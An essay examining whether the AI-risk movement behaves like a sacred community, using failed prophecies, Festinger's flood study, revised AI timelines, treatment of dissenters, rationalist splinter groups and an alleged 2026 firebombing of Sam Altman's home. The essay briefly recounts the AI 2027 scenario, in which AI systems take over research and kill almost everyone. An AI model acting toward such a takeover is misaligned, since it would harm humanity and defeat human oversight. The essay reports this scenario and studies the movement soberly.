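A member could accept the word "sacred" and defend it. People who hold a task sacred will work on it for years at low pay, even when self-interest would send them elsewhere. Hospitals and armies depend on this. Hanson answers that such people work hard at the wrong things because they dislike checking whether their work helps. This is a fair worry about AI safety, because nobody can show how much any grant has reduced the chance of extinction, though that would be just as hard to show if no donor treated the cause as sacred.

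### Two hundred failed prophecies

People who compare the movement to a religion usually go on to argue that its warnings deserve very little weight, because prophets have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 such predictions, most of them from the Abrahamic religions.

If the list is taken at face value, Laplace's rule gives the next prophecy a 1/202 chance of coming true, or about 0.5%, after 200 failures in a row. The same rule gave 11% for Landau-Taylor's seven technological fears. The result therefore depends mostly on whether the fear of AI is grouped with religious prophecies like the Second Coming or with technological fears like overpopulation and nuclear weapons, which is the question in dispute. Many of the religious prophets were also interpreting the same few chapters of the Bible, so their 200 predictions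 amount to far fewer than 200 separate tests.

Geraci says in *Engineering Prophecies* (2018) that the likeness to religious prophecy counts against the promises of Moravec and Kurzweil, since no apocalyptic vision has come true so far. But he grants that charts of technical progress are better evidence than a religious vision. His own objections are technical ones, that exponential growth can't continue forever and that forecasters who extend a curve leave out surprises and costs.

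Geraci also thought Kurzweil's work at Google, software that suggested short replies to emails, was a very long way from a godlike machine. It probably was, but the example is less convincing now. Software of that kind predicted likely words from the words before them, and a few years later much larger systems built on the same principle could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That doesn't make them godlike, but it shows why Geraci's technical objections need checking against each new model, while the comparison with Revelation stays the same.

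The fear's likeness to apocalyptic stories should still make people a little more cautious about accepting it, because exciting stories spread whether or not they are true. Suppose that a real danger becomes widely believed 60% of the time, a false alarm with a dull plot 5% of the time, and a false alarm with an apocalyptic plot 30% of the time. Learning that many people believe in a danger then multiplies the odds that it is real by 12 if the plot is dull, but only by 2 if it is apocalyptic. An outsider who knows only that the fear is popular should therefore discount it, perhaps heavily, but the plot can't weaken evidence from tests of how the systems behave.

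In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities and the survivors build a peaceful world state. It has every step of Thelot's plot, and a sensible reader could have dismissed it for that reason. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and in 1933 he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release atomic energy. Atomic bombs existed by 1945, but the peaceful world state never formed.

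## How the movement handles missed forecasts, dissent and violence

The campaign against nuclear weapons also had marches, texts and heroes, so finding these in the AI-risk movement doesn't show that its members hold their task sacred. Their behaviour under strain may show more, because that is when holding something sacred means giving something up. A sacred community would protect its central belief and punish people who betray it, while members of an ordinary cause would change their minds, quarrel and compromise in order to succeed. These two readings of the movement predict different behaviour when forecasts miss, insiders object, small groups go astray or somebody turns violent.

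### Festinger's flood and Kelly's archive

Most expectations about failed prophecy go back to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers secretly joined the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. Flying saucers were supposed to collect the believers beforehand. According to the book, when nothing happened, the committed members became surer than ever and began to seek the publicity they had earlier shunned. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people find it uncomfortable to hold a belief alongside evidence against it. Someone who has already lost a job over the belief may find it easier to seek reassurance by winning converts than to admit the mistake.

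If the AI-risk movement is a sacred community of this kind, its members are likely to respond to a missed forecast by explaining it away and recruiting harder, whereas members of an ordinary cause are likely to become less confident and say so.

But the flood story may be largely false. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, went through a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers and found that Martin's group had sought converts for months before the date. Her follower Charles Laughead, a doctor, had written to editors and publishers about the flood. *When Prophecy Fails* says none of them printed his announcement, but a magazine did in September 1954. The researchers' notes describe members "pounding, and forcing" five visiting teenagers to accept that they were among the saved.

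The researchers also influenced what they were studying. Martin's followers believed that Riecken had a high spiritual rank and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation, walked out, and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead said passionately that he had given up too much to doubt, which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his faith had returned. Martin brightened and wrote down a new message, which said that the group's goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood.

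The group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and she never defended the prediction in the 24 volumes of her later teachings. Kelly adds that other researchers mostly failed to find Festinger's effect. A Baha'i group that had predicted an apocalypse lost members and conviction afterwards, and Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after their predicted dates passed. He thinks scholars have overestimated how often such groups survive, because a surviving cult is easier to find and study than a defunct one.

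Kelly may overstate his case a little. Martin and the Laugheads believed in messages from aliens for years afterwards, and Kelly found no record that the Laugheads ever formally recanted. The blog post *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025) quotes a report in The Debrief that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the theory. One LessWrong reader, discussing the paper in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, suspected Kelly of "somewhat overselling the discrepancy" but admitted to having read neither the book nor the archive.

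If Kelly is even mostly right, cults often collapse after a failed prophecy, so critics can't treat the movement's survival after a missed forecast as typical cult behaviour. A better test is why the forecasters change their dates. Martin changed her story only after several dates had passed without the saucers arriving. Forecasters who follow evidence should sometimes move a date before it arrives, and move it earlier as well as later.

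### Forecasts that moved both ways

The movement's best-known missed forecast dates from 1999, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. Ben Garfinkel, who ran the Centre for the Governance of AI, cited this on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 as a reason to defer to Yudkowsky less. By then Yudkowsky had disowned much of his early work, which a prophet of the kind Festinger described would not do. However, he still expected doom, but from a different cause.

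In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill almost everyone by about 2030. Kokotajlo's own median date for such AI was 2028, a year later than the scenario's. In November 2025 he said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his estimate was now "around 2030". At the end of December his group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the previous one had.

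Opponents had already declared victory that summer, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. When Garrison Lovely interviewed leading members for his December article on the "undeterred" doomers, some had pushed their dates back a few years but still thought the danger serious and close. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, worried that if the boldest forecasts proved wrong, people would ignore later warnings.

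Hardly anyone in the movement had predicted catastrophe for 2025, so no prophecy had failed, even if its undeterred believers sound like the ones Festinger studied. A few extra years make little difference to somebody who thinks the world is unprepared. A forecast date that keeps receding isn't suspicious in itself. Someone who gives superintelligence a steady 10% chance of arriving each year will always put the date by which it has a 50% chance of arriving about six and a half years ahead, because the chance that it won't arrive in that time is 0.9^6.6, or about half.

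In February 2026 Kokotajlo's group also graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Later evidence suggested faster progress. *On AI Doom*, an essay written that May, describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a significant step up from earlier models on the evaluation group METR's chart of AI abilities. In April, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland had already brought their dates for automated coding forward by about a year and a half. By November, Paul Christiano had also become more confident that AI research would keep accelerating, as his Toronto lecture showed.

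This looks much more like an ordinary cause than like Festinger's account of Martin's group. Kokotajlo moved his date later even while opponents were mocking him for it, and moved it earlier when the models improved. But people who publish and grade forecasts are the members most likely to do well on this test. Members who say extinction is nearly certain but give no date can't miss a forecast in the same way.

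A few people in the movement have bet that the world will end by a set date. Greg Colbourn's larger bet runs until the end of 2027, and Yudkowsky's runs until 2030. If they lose, their reactions would be worth recording, although two people are a small sample.

### Critics, defectors and company staff

Religious groups often treat apostates more harshly than people who never believed, and a sacred community would also forbid members to work for the enemy. People in an ordinary cause resent critics too, but they mostly argue over whether the criticism is right and can disagree about tactics without expelling anyone.

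Robin Hanson, Holden Karnofsky and Christiano all kept their standing after publicly disputing Yudkowsky's views, and Garfinkel, another well-known critic, remained in charge of his centre. All four shared the movement's belief that AI matters enormously, or at least its taste for arguing about it, so none of these cases was a very hard test of its tolerance for dissent.

Defectors have had a harder time. In April 2025 three researchers left Epoch AI, a research group partly funded by the movement's donors, and started Mechanize, a company aiming to automate all work. Some former allies were furious, and Epoch's director joked online that he had got a "comms crisis" for his birthday. The anger fits the sacred reading, but people who had supported research to prepare society for AI also had an ordinary reason to object to the researchers using their expertise to speed AI up.

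The longest-running argument is about jobs at the AI companies. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who started the Secular Solstice, urged the careers organisation 80,000 Hours to take OpenAI off its job board. 80,000 Hours kept listing OpenAI's safety and security jobs, but not its other jobs. This compromise suggests that the movement does not regard the companies as taboo.

The dispute over whether safety staff should work at frontier AI companies sharpened in the autumn of 2026. On 8 October, a few weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. People who agree with him can point out that safety staff make a company's products easier to sell and make it look more respectable. Those who stay can answer that the most capable models are inside the companies, and that if every worried employee left, people who don't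 share their concerns would decide how to train those models. Which side is right depends on how much influence safety staff have, which outsiders can't see.

Campaigners have long asked people to quit tobacco companies and sell shares in oil firms, so a call to leave isn't a sign of religion. It would be if members began to treat everyone who stayed as unclean, but there is little evidence of that so far. A month after Bengio's piece appeared, Geoffrey Hinton introduced Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, at the lectures in Toronto. Ozy Brennan told Religion News Service about friends at Anthropic "who care deeply about the world going well", and about others who see the company as part of the problem.

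On the whole, the movement has handled dissent as ordinary movements do, but nearly all the evidence concerns prominent people. Nobody has followed a group of little-known critics to see whether they lost friends, grants or invitations, and people who left quietly are the hardest to find.

### High-pressure groups around the rationalists

Sacred communities tend to produce zealots who take the mission further than other members do and excuse harm done for its sake. Ordinary causes also have fringes, but one would expect their troubles to come mainly from bad leaders, money and personal quarrels.

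In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (*Asterisk*, 2025), Brennan counts "perhaps half a dozen" small groups with very strange beliefs. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with them, along with others who knew the early community. Brennan is a rationalist whose interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's best friend. That closeness helped people speak frankly but may also have made Brennan kinder to the wider community.

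Three of the groups did serious harm. The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists, have been linked to six violent deaths. Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, took part of its philosophy from a role-playing game, and former members describe sexual boundary violations and pressure to take drugs. Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers began to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental habits that seemed to pass from person to person, and many came to think that the occult was real. Eventually they had to work around colleagues' beliefs in magic even when deciding whose turn it was to fetch groceries.

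Most of Brennan's interviewees said these groups' beliefs came first, whereas academics who study such groups often treat beliefs as excuses and look for the real cause in isolation or a manipulative leader. The Zizians, for example, had argued for years that a person should always escalate when threatened. Maximilian Snyder, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering a witness against several Zizians, seems to have had little contact with the group's leader beyond reading her blog.

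Brennan blames two traits that rationalists admire: taking ideas seriously, which means acting on all the implications of a belief, and agency, which means being willing to break rules in pursuit of a goal. Both become dangerous in someone who has come to trust a charismatic friend instead of ordinary experts. Yudkowsky's early essays also seemed to promise that readers could remake their minds and join a small elite that would decide humanity's future. This promise appealed most to people with severe problems, who then found it hardest to leave a bad group, especially if it also housed them.

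The fear of AI made matters worse. Someone who expects extinction but lacks the skills for an AI safety job may join any group that seems to help. The stakes can also make every small failing feel enormous. "It's a story in which they matter," said an interviewee who knew the Zizians.

The same ideals did not cause this harm where people had practical work to do. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and each morning he told himself that the future of the universe depended on him getting out of bed. The community helped him learn practical skills and become less depressed, and he now works as a programmer and donates to charities that work on AI safety and global health. At Leverage, the team developing a cryptocurrency was healthier than the teams that spent ten hours at a time examining one another's minds. Brennan concludes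 that groups go wrong when they talk mostly about themselves and have no outside measure of success.

Nobody has counted the people involved, but as a rough guess, six groups of 20 would make about 120 people over more than a decade. That would be 4% of the roughly 3,000 people who answered the LessWrong census in 2016, and a smaller share of everyone who read the site, but 30% of the 400 rationalists who lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic. The 30% figure is too high, because people came and went over the years and some members lived elsewhere. Even so, someone who moved to Berkeley in a fragile state might well have met such a group, though an ordinary reader of the site was very unlikely to.

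One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, just dysfunctional in more interesting ways. That could be true of bad workplaces and abusive relationships, which are common everywhere, but it is less convincing for killings. At recent American homicide rates, there would be about one homicide every six years among 3,000 average people, whereas the six deaths linked to the Zizians occurred in less than three years. Because all six involve a single tiny group, though, they are very weak evidence about the rest of the community.

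The breakaway groups are the best evidence for the sacred reading, because several people in them let an overwhelming mission override ordinary limits. They are much weaker evidence about the movement as a whole, because its members don't share the beliefs about demons or the rule about escalation, and Yudkowsky has stayed well away from building communities. Other rationalists made Leverage's staff so uncomfortable at parties that many stopped coming, which showed disapproval but also left the staff more isolated.

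### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Followers of a sacred cause might honour or at least excuse somebody who used violence for it, whereas followers of an ordinary cause should disown such a person, if only because he damages its chances.

According to an FBI affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses belonging to the head of OpenAI at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate but hurt no one. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly struck the glass doors of the company's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, kerosene, a lighter and a document that listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors and discussed "our impending extinction".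 Its author wrote that since he was urging others to kill, he had to "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere".

The US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) lists two federal charges, the more serious carrying 5 to 20 years in prison. California prosecutors added charges, including the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, that carry 19 years to life, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). The defendant pleaded not guilty to attempted murder in May.

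His lawyer, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime, at best" (Gold, 2026, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail*). She attributed his actions to a mental health crisis and said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). She told the court he had been seeing a psychiatrist since February, but Courthouse News reported that a prosecutor complained the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. By July, Ward was saying he had been in acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court*). A judge then set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

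Police also considered whether he had help. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, though the call alone proves little about whether she was involved.

He was influenced by the movement's ideas, but his links to its organisations appear to have been slight. PauseAI said that he had no role in the group, although he had joined its public Discord forum about two years earlier. Transformer reported that he posted 34 messages there under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. PauseAI found no explicit calls to violence among them, but it had flagged one as ambiguous. But Religion News Service reported that he had mused about violence against technology leaders on an anti-AI Discord server,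 which it didn't name. In a podcast interview in January, he had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence.

PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation, as did the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky also denounced it, saying that "only law can prevent extinction". Transformer found that the attack was cheered mostly by people outside the movement, including Instagram users who joked about paying the suspect's bail.

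Organisations have legal reasons to condemn a crime, so their statements are only modest evidence of what members think. Their conduct before the attack is more convincing, because two groups disciplined people for excessive zeal, which is hard for a sacred community to do. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, the video producer from Baltimore, a little over two weeks after hiring him as its director of public engagement. Clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. That November, Stop AI expelled one of its founders, saying he had assaulted a colleague and renounced non-violence. It also warned the police that he might be a danger to AI developers.

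### Whether talk of certain extinction invites violence

On the day of the attack, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" bore moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence, and added a photograph of the murderer Charles Manson. Unlike Manson, who sent his followers to kill, Yudkowsky has told his readers not to kill. Altman responded more mildly. He acknowledged that critics of AI were sincerely concerned and asked everyone to calm their language so that there would be "fewer explosions in fewer homes", according to Local News Matters.

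A more careful version of Andreessen's charge is that the beliefs themselves can lead to violence, even without a cult leader. *On AI Doom* points out that the suspect's beliefs about the danger weren't far from those of leading people in the field. A young man who believes a few executives are about to kill everyone may conclude that attacking one of them is the lesser evil. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* made the warnings easier to misread as a call to violence, because it said governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by air strike. He meant that states should enforce a treaty, as they might one on nuclear weapons, not that readers should take up arms.

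To go from expecting doom to committing violence, a person must also believe the violence would work. Yudkowsky's argument about law is that it wouldn't, since other people would keep building AI if one executive died, and only a law that bound every company could stop them all. Transformer adds that decades of frightening talk about the climate haven't led to the attacks on oil executives one might expect, and that political organising gives angry people something better to do. But climate campaigners seldom say that everyone will die within a few years, so the comparison may be too comforting.

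One alleged attack can't show whether talk of certain extinction makes violence more likely. Researchers would need many more cases to show that it does. Millions of people think AI could end humanity, and almost none of them have hurt anyone. A man in psychosis might have fixed on another cause if he had never read about this one. People can also attack technologists without being part of a movement. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, worked alone and killed three people in a campaign against modern technology that ran from 1978 to 1995.

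Speakers can take precautions without knowing how large the risk is. Yudkowsky's argument that violence wouldn't work might not restrain a reader who thought it would work in a particular case. Brennan had made a firmer recommendation eight months before the attack, when writing about the breakaway groups. She said rationalists should consider talking about "ethical injunctions" against acts such as murder, which a person shouldn't commit even with a really good argument for them. That would make non-violence a sacred value in Philip Tetlock's sense, one that members refuse to trade away even to prevent extinction.
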